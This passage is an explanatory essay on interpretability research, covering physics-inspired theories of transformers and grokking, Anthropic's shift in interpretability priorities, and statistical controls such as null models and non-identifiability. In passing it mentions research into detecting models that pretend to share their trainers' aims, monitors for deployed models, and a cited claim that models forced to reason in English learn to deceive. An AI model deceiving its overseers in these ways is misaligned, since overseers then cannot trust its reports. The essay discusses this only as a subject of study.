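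The result was more surprising for a second process, which emits two random digits and then a third that is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ. The second digit is random whatever the first was, so a network could predict it equally well without any record of the first. But the network needs that record to predict the third digit. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the beliefs stored in the network closely followed the distances between the correct beliefs, with an R² of 0.95. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for.) Differences in the next-digit prediction alone gave an R² of only 0.31. Although the network had been trained to predict one digit ahead, it also held information about later digits.

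This is the best example so far of a prediction from physics about the inside of a network. The prediction was precise and could have failed, since someone had hand-built a transformer that solved the second process perfectly without storing its beliefs in this linear form. But the processes had at most five hidden states and three symbols, and the team did not test whether the network used the beliefs it stored.

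### From toy processes to language

Some of the later predictions were just as specific. An ideal observer updates its belief one symbol at a time, but a transformer processes the whole sequence in parallel, using a mechanism called attention to draw information from earlier positions. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out the best approximation to the ideal updates that attention could compute. For one version of Mess3, they predicted that the attention weight on a symbol would shrink by a factor of 0.55 with each step back, the same rate at which information about the hidden state fades. The trained network's attention matched this closely. The network also produced a different fractal partway through its computation, as the theory had predicted.

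Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained networks on five small processes running at once. Each combination of outputs appeared as one of 432 symbols, with no hint that the symbol had parts. Each process has three dimensions, so a network that tracked every combination would need 3⁵ − 1, or 242, dimensions to store its beliefs. A network that tracked each process separately would need 3 − 1, or two, for each process, and ten in all. The trained networks used about ten, even when they had room for far more. This is encouraging for interpretability, because a network that stores separate things separately should be easier to understand.

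Language is harder to study this way, because nobody can write down the hidden Markov model that generates English. Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the correct beliefs would become impossible to calculate for realistic data, and that a network could store them only in compressed form. Researchers have tried several ways around the problem, with mixed results.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) created the hidden states artificially by nudging a language model's activations in one of eight directions as it wrote ordinary text, moving only between neighbours on an imaginary ring. A small transformer trained on this text held a recognisable version of the ideal beliefs, with an R² of 0.49. But a control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, reached 0.41 on the same test. Most of the score therefore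 came from recognising the current direction, which takes no knowledge of how the directions follow one another. The average activations for the eight states were more convincing, because part of their arrangement formed a ring in the correct order. That order fitted better than any of the 2,519 other possible orders, and the control models showed nothing similar.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched a real language model, Gemma-2-9B, for groups of features that formed triangles or similar shapes. Five of the 13 candidates passed a test of whether position within the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature did. An experiment that pushed the model from one corner towards another supported only one of those five, and the support was weak because randomly chosen groups often scored about as well as the real ones. Levinson, who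 had funding from Shai and Riechers's research group, Simplex, calls the results preliminary.

A successful probe is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) recovered beliefs about as well from untrained transformers as from trained ones, and as well or better from the last four symbols alone. This doesn't refute the original study, where the fit improved during training, but it shows that beliefs about some processes are so easy to recover that a successful probe proves little.

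A network may not use a belief it has learned. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, took small transformers that stored beliefs and trained them further on a task that ignored part of the information. After one common kind of training, a probe could still read that part at 98% of its original level, but its influence on the network's choices had fallen to 15%, a drop that the probe alone would not have revealed.

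A good match with the ideal belief also doesn't show how the network arrived at it. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models sequences from 75 hidden Markov models. The models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the sequences grew longer, but no single known algorithm matched their behaviour throughout. In a small transformer that the researchers trained, a simple formula applied to a window of recent symbols accounted for almost all of its behaviour. The theory describes what a perfect predictor has to know, but it doesn't explain how language models, which predict text imperfectly, make their predictions.

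### Two explanations of grokking

Physicists can also ask how a network develops during training. One strange example is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022. A network learns all its training examples but fails on new ones, as though it had memorised the answers. Then, after much more training with apparently nothing left to learn, it starts getting new ones right as well.

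The standard test problem is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 20 is 7. In a typical set-up, *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums for training and the rest for testing.

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), all from the physics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for an effective theory of grokking in *Towards Understanding Grokking*. In physics, an effective theory describes a system using only the few quantities that matter at a given scale. An engineer can use one to predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

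In a toy model of addition, the network assigns each number a position in space, adds the positions of the two inputs and reads the answer from the result. If the positions of 1 and 4 add up to the same point as those of 2 and 3, a network trained on only one of these sums will get the other right too. Training moves the positions towards an arrangement where such sums match, and with enough examples only a regular arrangement is possible. A theory of this process can therefore predict how fast the structure forms and how that depends on the amount of training data.

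They also mapped how the network behaved under different training settings, much as a physicist maps the temperatures and pressures at which water freezes or boils. With some settings the network learned the rule promptly, which they called comprehension. With others it grokked, memorised the examples without ever learning the rule, or learned nothing, which they called confusion. Useful structure formed only in a "Goldilocks zone" between memorisation and confusion.

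Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, instead took apart small transformers that had learned modular addition. They found that the networks turned each number into an angle and added the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The networks stored sines and cosines and combined them using rules from school trigonometry, such as

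cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was present at each point in training. The network first memorised the examples, then gradually built the circuit for adding angles, and finally removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the parts responsible for the correct method appeared before the sudden improvement, which came during the final stage, when the memorised answers stopped interfering.

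These explanations are compatible but useful for different purposes. The effective theory is the place to start for finding out how much data a network needs, but checking whether a particular network adds correctly for the right reason requires the circuit. Safety researchers more often have the second kind of question.

Both have limits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit for the same sums, so an explanation of one network may not fit another. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) examines grokking in Gaussian processes, statistical models that have no circuits, and notes that none of the existing theories could explain it there. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), published four years after Liu and colleagues' theory, offers another account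 of how networks learn to add, based on weight decay, a training rule that steadily pulls weights towards zero.

### A mechanics of learning

Some theorists think the scattered results are starting to fit together. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), by Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve co-authors, proposes calling the emerging field "learning mechanics". Simon has a doctorate in physics, and Kunin's research draws on statistics, physics and neuroscience. In an interview published by the AI company Imbue, Kunin explains the name by saying that learning is a kind of movement. As a network trains, its weights move through the space of possible weights, and physicists have spent centuries developing ways to describe movement.

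Their evidence includes simplified problems with exact solutions, informative extreme cases, and simple equations for large-scale quantities. They also point to progress in separating the effects of different training settings, and to patterns that recur in very different networks.

Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved one such simplified problem in 2014, and the smallest version fits in a few lines. Suppose a network has two weights in a row, a and b, so that it multiplies its input by u = ab, and suppose the correct multiplier is s. If the two weights start out equal and training proceeds in very small steps, u changes at the rate

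du/dt = 2u(s − u)

u changes slowly when it is near zero or near s, and quickly in between. If s is 1 and u starts at one millionth, u takes about 5.8 units of time to reach 0.1 but only another 2.2 to reach 0.9. The output therefore barely changes for a long time and then changes rapidly, even though the equation is smooth. If s is 2, u reaches a tenth of its target after 3.1 units, so the network learns strong patterns before weak ones. This shows how gradual changes in the weights can produce an abrupt change in performance, though it differs from grokking, in which the network has already learned its training examples before the abrupt change.

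Simon's best practical example is μTransfer, a technique by Greg Yang and colleagues. Before training a model, engineers must choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. A large model is too expensive to train repeatedly, so they would like to find good settings on a small one, but the best settings for a small model are often wrong for a large one.

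Part of the reason is that each unit in a wider layer adds up more signals. If a layer is twice as wide and each weight changes by the same amount, the total can change about twice as much. With Adam, a common training method, halving the hidden layers' learning rate whenever the width doubles corrects for this. Simon compares this to testing a scale model of a bridge, which is informative only if the engineer knows how strength changes with size. He says μTransfer was widely used around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that its ideas are now part of how people think about building larger models.

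Theory of this kind can save companies a lot of money, but it is less clear that it helps anyone understand what a trained model is doing. Simon and Kunin describe mechanistic interpretability as the biology of deep learning and their own field as its physics, and Simon concedes that it would be very hard to explain human thought from quantum physics alone. By the same reasoning, a good theory of learning rates won't reveal whether a model is deceiving its users. Imbue funds Simon's work, but its chief technology officer, Josh Albrecht, pointed out in the interview that many practitioners have long regarded theory as useless.

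Another group wants to bring the physics and the biology together. Its programme, Physics Inspired Ambitious Mechanistic Interpretability, held a workshop in April 2026. "Ambitious" means aiming for explanations faithful enough to support statistical guarantees about how a model can fail, which present methods cannot offer. One approach is to generate artificial data with a known hierarchical structure and check whether interpretability tools find it, which applies the logic of the pendulum study to the inside of a network. Another applies a method that particle physicists use to spot rare events to a language model's activations, to look for signs that the model is only pretending to share its trainers' aims.

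### A taste for simplicity

Lauren Greenspan, who is trying to apply quantum field theory to neural networks, supports this kind of research but is wary of it. She warns that theoretical physicists tend to overvalue simplicity. For instance, they like to assume that random quantities follow a bell curve, because that makes the mathematics manageable. Text from the web is much messier, and the behaviour of a large model may depend on engineering details that outsiders never see. She also suggests that physicists' intuitions may work in physics only because so much established physics already supports them. AI has no such foundation, and she thinks it would be risky to let one discipline decide too early what counts as good science in the field.

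The belief-state research supports her first warning. Its predictions were excellent for processes with three hidden states, but the evidence weakened as researchers moved towards natural language. μTransfer relies on an equally crude simplification, yet it works on very large models, probably because it deals with sums over thousands of units, where individual details mostly average out, as they do in a gas. Those details can't be ignored when the aim is to find which of many possible mechanisms a particular model uses to answer a particular question.

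### Does AI need to be interpretable?

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, argued in a 2022 essay in Nature Reviews Physics that humans will not be able to interpret AI and do not need to. Anna Golubeva, who knew him through an institute for AI and physics, replied the same month in *On interpretability in AI* (Golubeva, 2022) that she "maximally" disagreed. By her account, Schwartz compared the number of weights in large language models with the number of connections in a brain, expected the models to overtake us, and asked why such machines should be able to explain themselves to us.

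Golubeva objects that he considered what AI might achieve in physics but ignored how people already used it. Her main example is a model for classifying medical x-rays that worked well on images from the laboratory that supplied its training data and badly on images from another. Investigators found that it relied largely on the laboratories' markers at the edges of the images. After they corrected this, its accuracy still varied with the imaging device and the patient's age and ethnicity. She concludes that unless people understand what determines a model's output, they must either use it only where they can check its answers or take a risk they can't measure.

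Golubeva has the better argument on the need for interpretability, because a patient can't wait to find out whether a diagnosis was right. Schwartz's position is strongest where results are easy to check. If a computer can verify every step of a proof, a mathematician can accept it without knowing how the model found it, although the Fields medallists would say that something is still missing. Some of Golubeva's other points are now outdated, including her claims that AI models were not goal-seeking agents and that language models were far from able to write a coherent scientific paper.

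Her x-ray example also supports less than she might like. It is a good argument for being able to catch specific faults, which is a more modest goal than understanding everything. The investigators found the problem by removing parts of the input and seeing what changed. They did not need a complete explanation of the network, let alone a theory of how it had learned.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

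Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved towards the modest goal. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team would put less effort into fully explaining neural networks and more into safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into ordinary text was going better. Anthropic already based monitors for deployed models on such tools, though Lindsey said they were not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

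This suggests that a full explanation of a large model is not close, since the team had strong reasons to want one and unusually good access to the models. It is also a reason to be more sceptical of the ambitious physics programme, which has an even more demanding goal and whose researchers have less access to the leading models.

Anthropic's decision is much weaker evidence about whether theory-led research is worth doing. An 18-month limit suits a company that releases new models every few months and has to monitor them now. The same limit would have ruled out most of the physics in this field, including Hopfield's network, which took decades to lead to practical uses. Academics can wait longer, and the Simons Collaboration exists partly to let them. The decision also doesn't count against learning mechanics, which is mostly about predicting how training will go and doesn't depend on a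 complete account of any one model.

Anthropic's new direction may even create work for physicists. A tool that translates activations into text can produce a fluent, plausible description that is wrong, and with a large model there is usually no independent record to check it against. To find out how often this happens, researchers need networks whose internal states they already know. A transformer trained on Mess3 is one of the few. If the tool works there, researchers would still have to show that it works on Claude, which is harder.

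## What can statisticians add to interpretability?

A tool that translates activations into a fluent but wrong description has produced a false positive, a finding of something that isn't there. Statisticians have studied false positives for about a century and have standard ways of limiting them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after an experiment on a dead salmon, argues that interpretability researchers need these methods because many of their techniques produce plausible explanations even for networks that have learned nothing.

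### A salmon in the scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. fMRI divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and tracks a signal related to blood flow in each one. Researchers usually test each voxel separately for a change in signal when the pictures appear, and some of the salmon's voxels passed this test.

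They passed because there were so many tests. Researchers commonly call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. When there is no real effect, this rule gives a false positive 5% of the time, or about 50 times in 1,000 tests. Testing each of the 130,000 voxels in a typical fMRI scan would produce about 6,500 false positives, and about 130 even with a threshold of 0.001.

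The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.05 / 1,000, or 0.00005. The expected number of false positives falls from 50 to 0.05, so the chance of getting even one is at most 5%. However, real but modest effects often fail such a strict test.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict rule in 1995, which limits the share of false positives among the accepted results. The researcher sorts the 1,000 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.00005, the second with 2 × 0.00005, and so on. If the fortieth is below 40 × 0.00005, or 0.002, the researcher can accept the first 40 results and expect about two, at most, to be false.

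Science News' *Trawling the brain* reported that the salmon's brain showed no activity after a correction of this kind. *Go Figure* complains that people still cite the study as proof that fMRI is unreliable, when its message was only that researchers should correct for multiple comparisons.

The salmon team came from psychology and brain science departments and were repeating advice that their field already had. *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study*, published a year earlier, told researchers to state how many tests they had run and how they had corrected for them. According to *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, 41% of 241 studies published between 2007 and 2012 reported no formal correction. Brain scientists could find the right method in any statistics textbook, but this did not ensure that they used it.

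### A language model with nothing in it

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers gave a copy random weights and did not train it, so it could not have learned anything about language or about whether a reviewer liked a film. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged each layer's activations over the words in each sentence.

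For each layer, they found the combinations of activations that varied most from sentence to sentence, and tested whether each one was correlated with the sentiment of the review. Many of the correlations had p-values below 0.05. They deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, to copy the mistake in the salmon study, and they did not expect these weak correlations to remain significant after a correction. They also trained a simple probe on each layer. On sentences not used in training, the probes distinguished favourable from hostile ones better than chance.

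The probe's success is harder to dismiss than the salmon's voxels because it is probably real. A random network turns the same words into the same numbers every time, so its activations contain information about its input, whereas the dead salmon's brain contained none about the photographs. A sentence containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference even though the numbers are scrambled. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network had computed the sentiment.

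Other techniques have similar problems. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, can still look plausible after someone randomises the network's weights. Sparse autoencoders re-express a model's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Thomas Heap and colleagues applied them to transformers with random weights, and some of the resulting features looked meaningful. The belief-state research is another example, because Abdullah X recovered beliefs from its untrained transformers about as well as from trained ones.

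### Random networks as a control

A drug trial compares patients who take the drug with patients who take a placebo. The equivalent in interpretability is a null model, a comparison system known to lack the effect sought. The researcher applies the same technique to the trained network and to a number of random ones, and asks whether the trained network scores higher. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

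where B is the number of random networks and k is the number of them that score at least as high as the trained one.

If training added nothing, the trained network would be one more random draw, equally likely to finish anywhere in the ranking. Among 21 networks, one trained and 20 random, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of coming first. When the trained network comes first, k is 0 and p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The smallest possible p is exactly 0.05 with 19 random networks and about 0.0099 with 100. If two of the 20 random networks matched the trained one, p would be 3/21, or about 0.14, and the researcher would have little reason to believe the explanation.

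Twenty networks are enough for a single claim, but researchers often test every layer. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 / 12, or about 0.0042, and reaching it requires at least 239 random networks. This is still practical for a model of BERT's size because random networks need no training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments, each with 100 random networks. The first used 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions of BERT. The trained BERT may still encode information about sentiment. Its later layers had a larger advantage over the random networks, and a larger sample might have made the difference significant.

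In the second experiment, probes had to identify each word's part of speech in 500 sentences. Only the middle layers of BERT were significantly better than the random networks. The other layers contain plenty of information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the words themselves. For example, "the" is an article regardless of how the network processes it, but a comparison with random guessing attributes that information to the network.

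The third experiment revisited a claim by Wes Gurnee and the physicist Max Tegmark. They had found that a probe could read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, which suggested that the model had something like a map of the world. The new experiment kept the learned embeddings of Pythia-160m, a small language model, and randomised only the layers above them. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each word before the first layer. A probe on the embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, and the trained layers ended clearly above that. So the trained layers seem to add to the map, though the embeddings already contain a good deal of it.

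This last comparison shows how much a result depends on the choice of null model. Randomising the whole network tests whether training mattered. Randomising only some layers tests what those layers contributed, and using a half-trained copy tests what the rest of the training added. Shuffling the labels, as Shai and colleagues did with the beliefs, tests only whether the probe could have found a pattern in noise. The untrained BERT would probably pass the shuffling test, because its activations carry information about the words.

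### Four ways to be wrong

A control removes some false findings, but a result can beat every random network and still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four kinds of failure that researchers tend to lump together as fragility:

- **Estimation error** means that the answer depends on chance, such as which reviews the researcher happened to use or which random numbers started the analysis. Forgetting to correct for multiple comparisons also belongs here.
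- **Misspecification** means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. Someone who looks for a single sentiment unit will run into this if the network spreads sentiment over hundreds of units.
- **Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, so the evidence cannot single one out.
- **A mismatch between claim and measurement** means that the researcher measured one thing and claimed another. An example is treating a successful probe as proof that the network uses the information.

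The active voxels in the salmon scan resulted from estimation error. The untrained BERT result also involved estimation error, because its correlations were uncorrected, and the claim did not match what was measured. Standard statistical practice deals with estimation error, and good null models catch many mismatches between claim and measurement. Non-identifiability is harder to address, and the paper treats it as the main problem in the field.

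To make it precise, the researchers define an interpretability task by three choices: which questions an explanation should answer about the network, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure the error in an answer. The questions may be about what the network does when left alone, or about what it would do if someone changed an activation. The score of an explanation e, called its risk, is

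L(e) = E[ D( q(C), Sₑ(q) ) ]

Here C is the network together with the inputs of interest, q is a question drawn from the chosen set, and q(C) is the true answer. Sₑ(q) is the answer obtained from the explanation e, D measures how far apart the two answers are, and E[ ] is the average over the questions. If D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, an explanation that yields correct answers to 90 questions out of 100 has a risk of 0.1.

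This abstract description covers methods that otherwise have little in common. With a probe, the questions are about a property of each input, the allowed explanations are simple formulas, and the risk is the probe's error. A circuit is the part of a network that does a particular job. In a search for one, the question is what the network would output if everything outside the circuit were switched off, and the allowed explanations are the possible sub-networks.

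A task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest risk, ignoring differences that don't matter. If several explanations tie for the lowest risk, the paper says researchers should report all of them, not just the one their software found.

### Two paths to the same answer

A simple example of non-identifiability is a network with one input, X, which is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input. The output is 1 if A or B is 1, and 0 otherwise. Either unit alone would be enough to produce the same output.

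Suppose a researcher looks for the circuit by keeping some units and holding the others at 0. There are four possible circuits. The last two columns of the table show what happens when the researcher gives the network an input of 0 but forces one unit to 1.

| Units kept | Output for X = 1 | Output for X = 0 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
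| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, three of the four circuits match the full network perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because A alone and B alone are equally small, and swapping them leaves the network unchanged. When the units are forced to particular values, only the circuit with both units always gives the right output. The circuit with only B does not depend on A, so it gives the wrong output when A is forced to 1, and the circuit with only A fails in the same way when B is forced to 1.

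The risk formula gives the same result. Suppose X is 1 half the time, and the researcher asks three kinds of question equally often: what the network does normally, what it does when A is forced to 1, and what it does when B is forced to 1. The circuit with only B is wrong on half the inputs for one of the three questions, so its risk is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. The circuit with only A also has a risk of 1/6, and the circuit with both units has a risk of 0.

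If A and B both triggered some dangerous behaviour, a safety team that had found only A could switch A off and see no change in the behaviour. Something like this happens in language models. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that when they removed parts that seemed important, other parts sometimes made up for the loss. They called this the hydra effect.

More data of the same kind cannot solve the problem. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (Sosa and Betancourt, 2026) proves this for statistical questions in general. Suppose two possible states of the world would produce exactly the same data but require different answers. A reliable method would have to settle near the correct answer in each case. But because the data are the same, the method must behave the same way in both cases, so it cannot settle near two different answers.

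For example, if 10% of people test positive for a disease, perhaps 10% have it and the test is perfect. Or perhaps only about 5% have it, and the test also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Testing another million people would measure the rate of positive results more precisely, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right. That would take a different experiment to measure how often the test is wrong.

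Interpretability researchers can run almost any experiment they like on a network, which doctors cannot do with patients. When only two units are involved, the right experiments are obvious. But in a large model with many overlapping paths, nobody knows in advance which experiments would tell the paths apart, and there are far too many to try them all.

The claim that most common interpretability tasks are not identifiable rests on less evidence than the two-unit proof might suggest. Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even when they required the circuits to be both accurate and minimal. This is strong evidence about small networks, but the evidence about large ones is indirect, such as the hydra effect and the fact that minor choices in the analysis change which circuit it finds. The evidence is still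 enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who claims to have found *the* mechanism behind a behaviour.

### What the critics might say

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that most of the fixes for these failures so far, such as random baselines and limits on how complex a probe can be, are statistical methods under other names. This is its answer to anyone who could object that each failure is specific to one technique and that better techniques will fix it. The paper's point is fair, though it also shows that machine learning researchers can find such fixes without anyone telling them that they are doing statistics.

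A realist might object that a network runs one particular algorithm, whatever the researcher's questions are. This is compatible with the paper's argument, but the realist still needs evidence that rules out the other algorithms to discover that one, which is the same problem. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi suggest choosing between explanations by their virtues, such as simplicity. That helps in many cases, but in the two-unit network it leaves a tie.

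Sebastian Bordt and colleagues also take a statistical view, in which an explanation summarises what a model does, much as an average summarises a set of numbers. This works for describing behaviour, but a statement such as "this unit carries out this step" implies a prediction about what would happen if someone removed the unit, and no summary of undisturbed behaviour can test that prediction.

The most persuasive of the objections is that engineers may care only about whether a tool is useful, since that is what a safety team ultimately wants. If a monitor catches more dangerous outputs than the alternatives, perhaps nobody needs to know why. But a test of usefulness can mislead too. Catching 90% of the dangerous outputs in a test set is much less impressive if the same method catches 85% when applied to random activations.

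The framework does not cover exploratory work, in which researchers look for ideas to test later, or studies of whether people find an explanation helpful. It also excludes systems that do not fit a fixed causal model with a fixed range of inputs. Excluding exploratory work is sensible but easy to abuse, since researchers can describe their results as exploratory in one paragraph and as a discovery in the abstract. The last exclusion could become a serious limitation as companies release agents that browse the web and write their own notes, because such an agent's behaviour partly determines its next input.

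The practical advice is for researchers to say what they are trying to explain, report how well the explanation fits and how much it varies, compare it with a null model, and state which alternatives they have not ruled out. They don't have to write out the formula. They can still choose questions that favour a theory they prefer, but readers can at least see that they did.

### What statisticians propose

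Statisticians have written surprisingly little about any of this in their own publications. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (Ji, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) aims to draw the profession into research on language models. Its ten authors include the statisticians Weijie Su and Linjun Zhang, as well as machine learning researchers at Meta. The chapter on trustworthy models covers uncertainty, watermarks, privacy, interpretability, fairness and alignment.

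The passage on watermarks shows what statisticians can do with a well-defined problem. In one scheme, a secret key randomly divides the vocabulary into green and red words, and the model slightly favours the green ones. If half the words are green, a human writer who doesn't know the key will use about 100 green words in a 200-word text, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A text with 140 green words is nearly six standard deviations above that, so it is almost certainly watermarked. Computer scientists invented the scheme, and researchers later derived the best possible test for detecting it.

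That analysis works because everyone knows exactly what the null hypothesis is. The passage on interpretability contains much less analysis of this kind. It describes circuits and the three conditions they should meet: a circuit should do the task as well as the whole model, contain every part the model uses for it, and contain nothing else. It mentions in a single sentence that Claudia Shi and colleagues devised hypothesis tests for these conditions. For future research, the overview suggests editing models and making them interpretable from the start, neither of which is especially statistical.

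It does mention one line of work in which statisticians have described what happens inside networks. In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and the statistician David Donoho reported a regularity called neural collapse. When a network that classifies images trains long enough, its last-layer activations for all pictures of rabbits gather around one point, and those for turtles around another. The points for the different classes end up equally far apart, so the points for three classes form an equilateral triangle. Su and Hangfeng He later found that each layer of a language model improves the prediction of the next word by about the same proportion. These regularities are impressive, but like the physicists' laws of training, they describe how networks behave in general and do not explain how a particular model reached a given answer.

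The overview later appeared in *The American Statistician*. Zheng's (2026) discussion of it, *Probing the Stochastic Machine*, is mainly about teaching. In one exercise, students ask a chatbot for 30 random digits, collect and tally the answers, and find too many sevens and too few repeats. In another, graduate students give a language model the same data analysis several times, with small changes to the instructions, and record how much the conclusions vary. This would be good training for interpretability research, where results also depend on small decisions in the analysis, but Zheng does not discuss circuits or probes.

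In *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, Su (2025) argues that statisticians should mostly study the inputs and outputs of language models, because the models are too large and too varied in design for anyone to derive their behaviour from first principles. He compares this to medicine, where he says statistics is more common than in physics because doctors know less about the underlying mechanisms. In a footnote, he acknowledges mechanistic interpretability but says that it takes a lot of computing and usually gives only partial insights, and he leaves it out of his list of research topics.

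Su is probably right that no one will soon derive a large model's behaviour from a few equations, but that is no reason for statisticians to leave the inside of models to others. Researchers can read every signal in a neural network, switch off one unit at a time and make 100 copies with random connections, none of which a doctor can do with a patient's brain. Partial insights are the kind that need a margin of error. The argument that this work takes too much computing is also weak, because several of the controls need at most one run of the model.

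Sosa and Betancourt give a better account of when interpretability matters. They say a prediction can be well supported even if nobody understands the model behind it, but accuracy is not enough when someone has to challenge a decision about their own case or an official has to know when to intervene. They use "statistical warrant" to mean the whole chain of reasons connecting data to a claim, including who is accountable if the claim turns out to be wrong.

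### Is AI statistics?

The Royal Statistical Society's policy paper *AI is Statistics* (2 March 2026) is bolder. It makes nine recommendations, most of them about public understanding, the evaluation of AI systems and government policy. The last two are the most relevant to interpretability. Recommendation 8 is that government and industry should fund statistical methods of evaluating and interpreting "LLM-derived features". In context, this mainly concerns cases where an analyst uses a language model to turn text into numbers and then uses those numbers in another statistical model. Recommendation 9 is that funding bodies should support research that combines statistics, mathematics and AI interpretability, with a focus on monitoring, governance and safety.

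The title is true in one sense, because a language model learns probabilities from data and picks each word according to them. This means, for example, that an answer is one draw from many possible answers, and that an accuracy figure without a margin of error can mislead. But AI also depends on linear algebra, calculus, numerical optimisation and computer science, as acknowledged in a footnote. By the same standard, one could call AI physics on the basis of Hopfield's network.

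The slogan is of little use for understanding how models work. The small transformers that learned to add on a clock were also statistical models, trained on examples to predict an answer, but knowing that would not have helped anyone discover that they were adding angles. The Society also claims that the statistical nature of language models makes them fundamentally different from human thinking, but a system can learn a sensible method from statistical patterns. To support the claim, the paper cites an article on the website Towards Data Science, but that article's title describes language models as "mirroring human thinking".

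Su uses the word "statistics" more carefully. In the broad sense, it covers any method that learns from data, including neural networks, while in the narrow sense it means estimating quantities that people can interpret and saying how uncertain the estimates are. The title of the Society's paper is defensible in the broad sense, but the expertise the Society wants governments to fund is mostly of the narrow kind. A good argument for funding it would show that this expertise improves AI systems or catches their faults, which does not follow from a definition of statistics.

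The section on practitioners also contains an embarrassing citation. It says that research by OpenAI has shown that forcing models to explain their thinking in English leads to deception, but the footnote cites a Medium post by DevBoost Lab, *GPT-6: The AI That Thinks in Its Own Secret Language*, instead of the research. Even if the post is accurate, a paper about the need for rigorous evidence should have cited the study itself, so that readers could see what the researchers did and how far the result applies.

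Elsewhere the Society recommends gradient-based importance scores for seeing which features drive a model's output. Saliency maps are often made from such scores, and some look just as convincing on a randomised network. The paper does not mention comparing the scores with those from a randomised network, which is the advice one would most expect from statisticians.

### Joining or borrowing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests by its own example that interpretability researchers can borrow statistical methods without statisticians. At least part of the work took place at UMR 5217, a computer science laboratory in Grenoble, with support from an AI institute there. The acknowledgements mention no statistics department. These details don't establish what each author trained in, but they make the paper a poor example of outsiders correcting machine learning. In the salmon study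 a decade and a half earlier, psychologists likewise used a standard statistical correction to criticise other brain researchers.

The tests for circuits are a better example of the two fields working together. Shi worked on them with interpretability researchers and David Blei, a professor of statistics and computer science at Columbia. The work needed people who knew which properties of a circuit were worth testing and people who knew how to build a test that did not depend on convenient assumptions about the data.

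Zhang (2025), in *The Statistician's Axioms*, tells his fellow statisticians that their role in the era of language models is central. *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, is less enthusiastic. It suggests that much of the dispute between Su and the computer scientist Ben Recht is about framing. Su asks in his title whether language models "need" statistical foundations, but argues in his abstract that they would "benefit" from them. The second claim is much easier to accept, because companies built very capable language models with little help from statistics departments.

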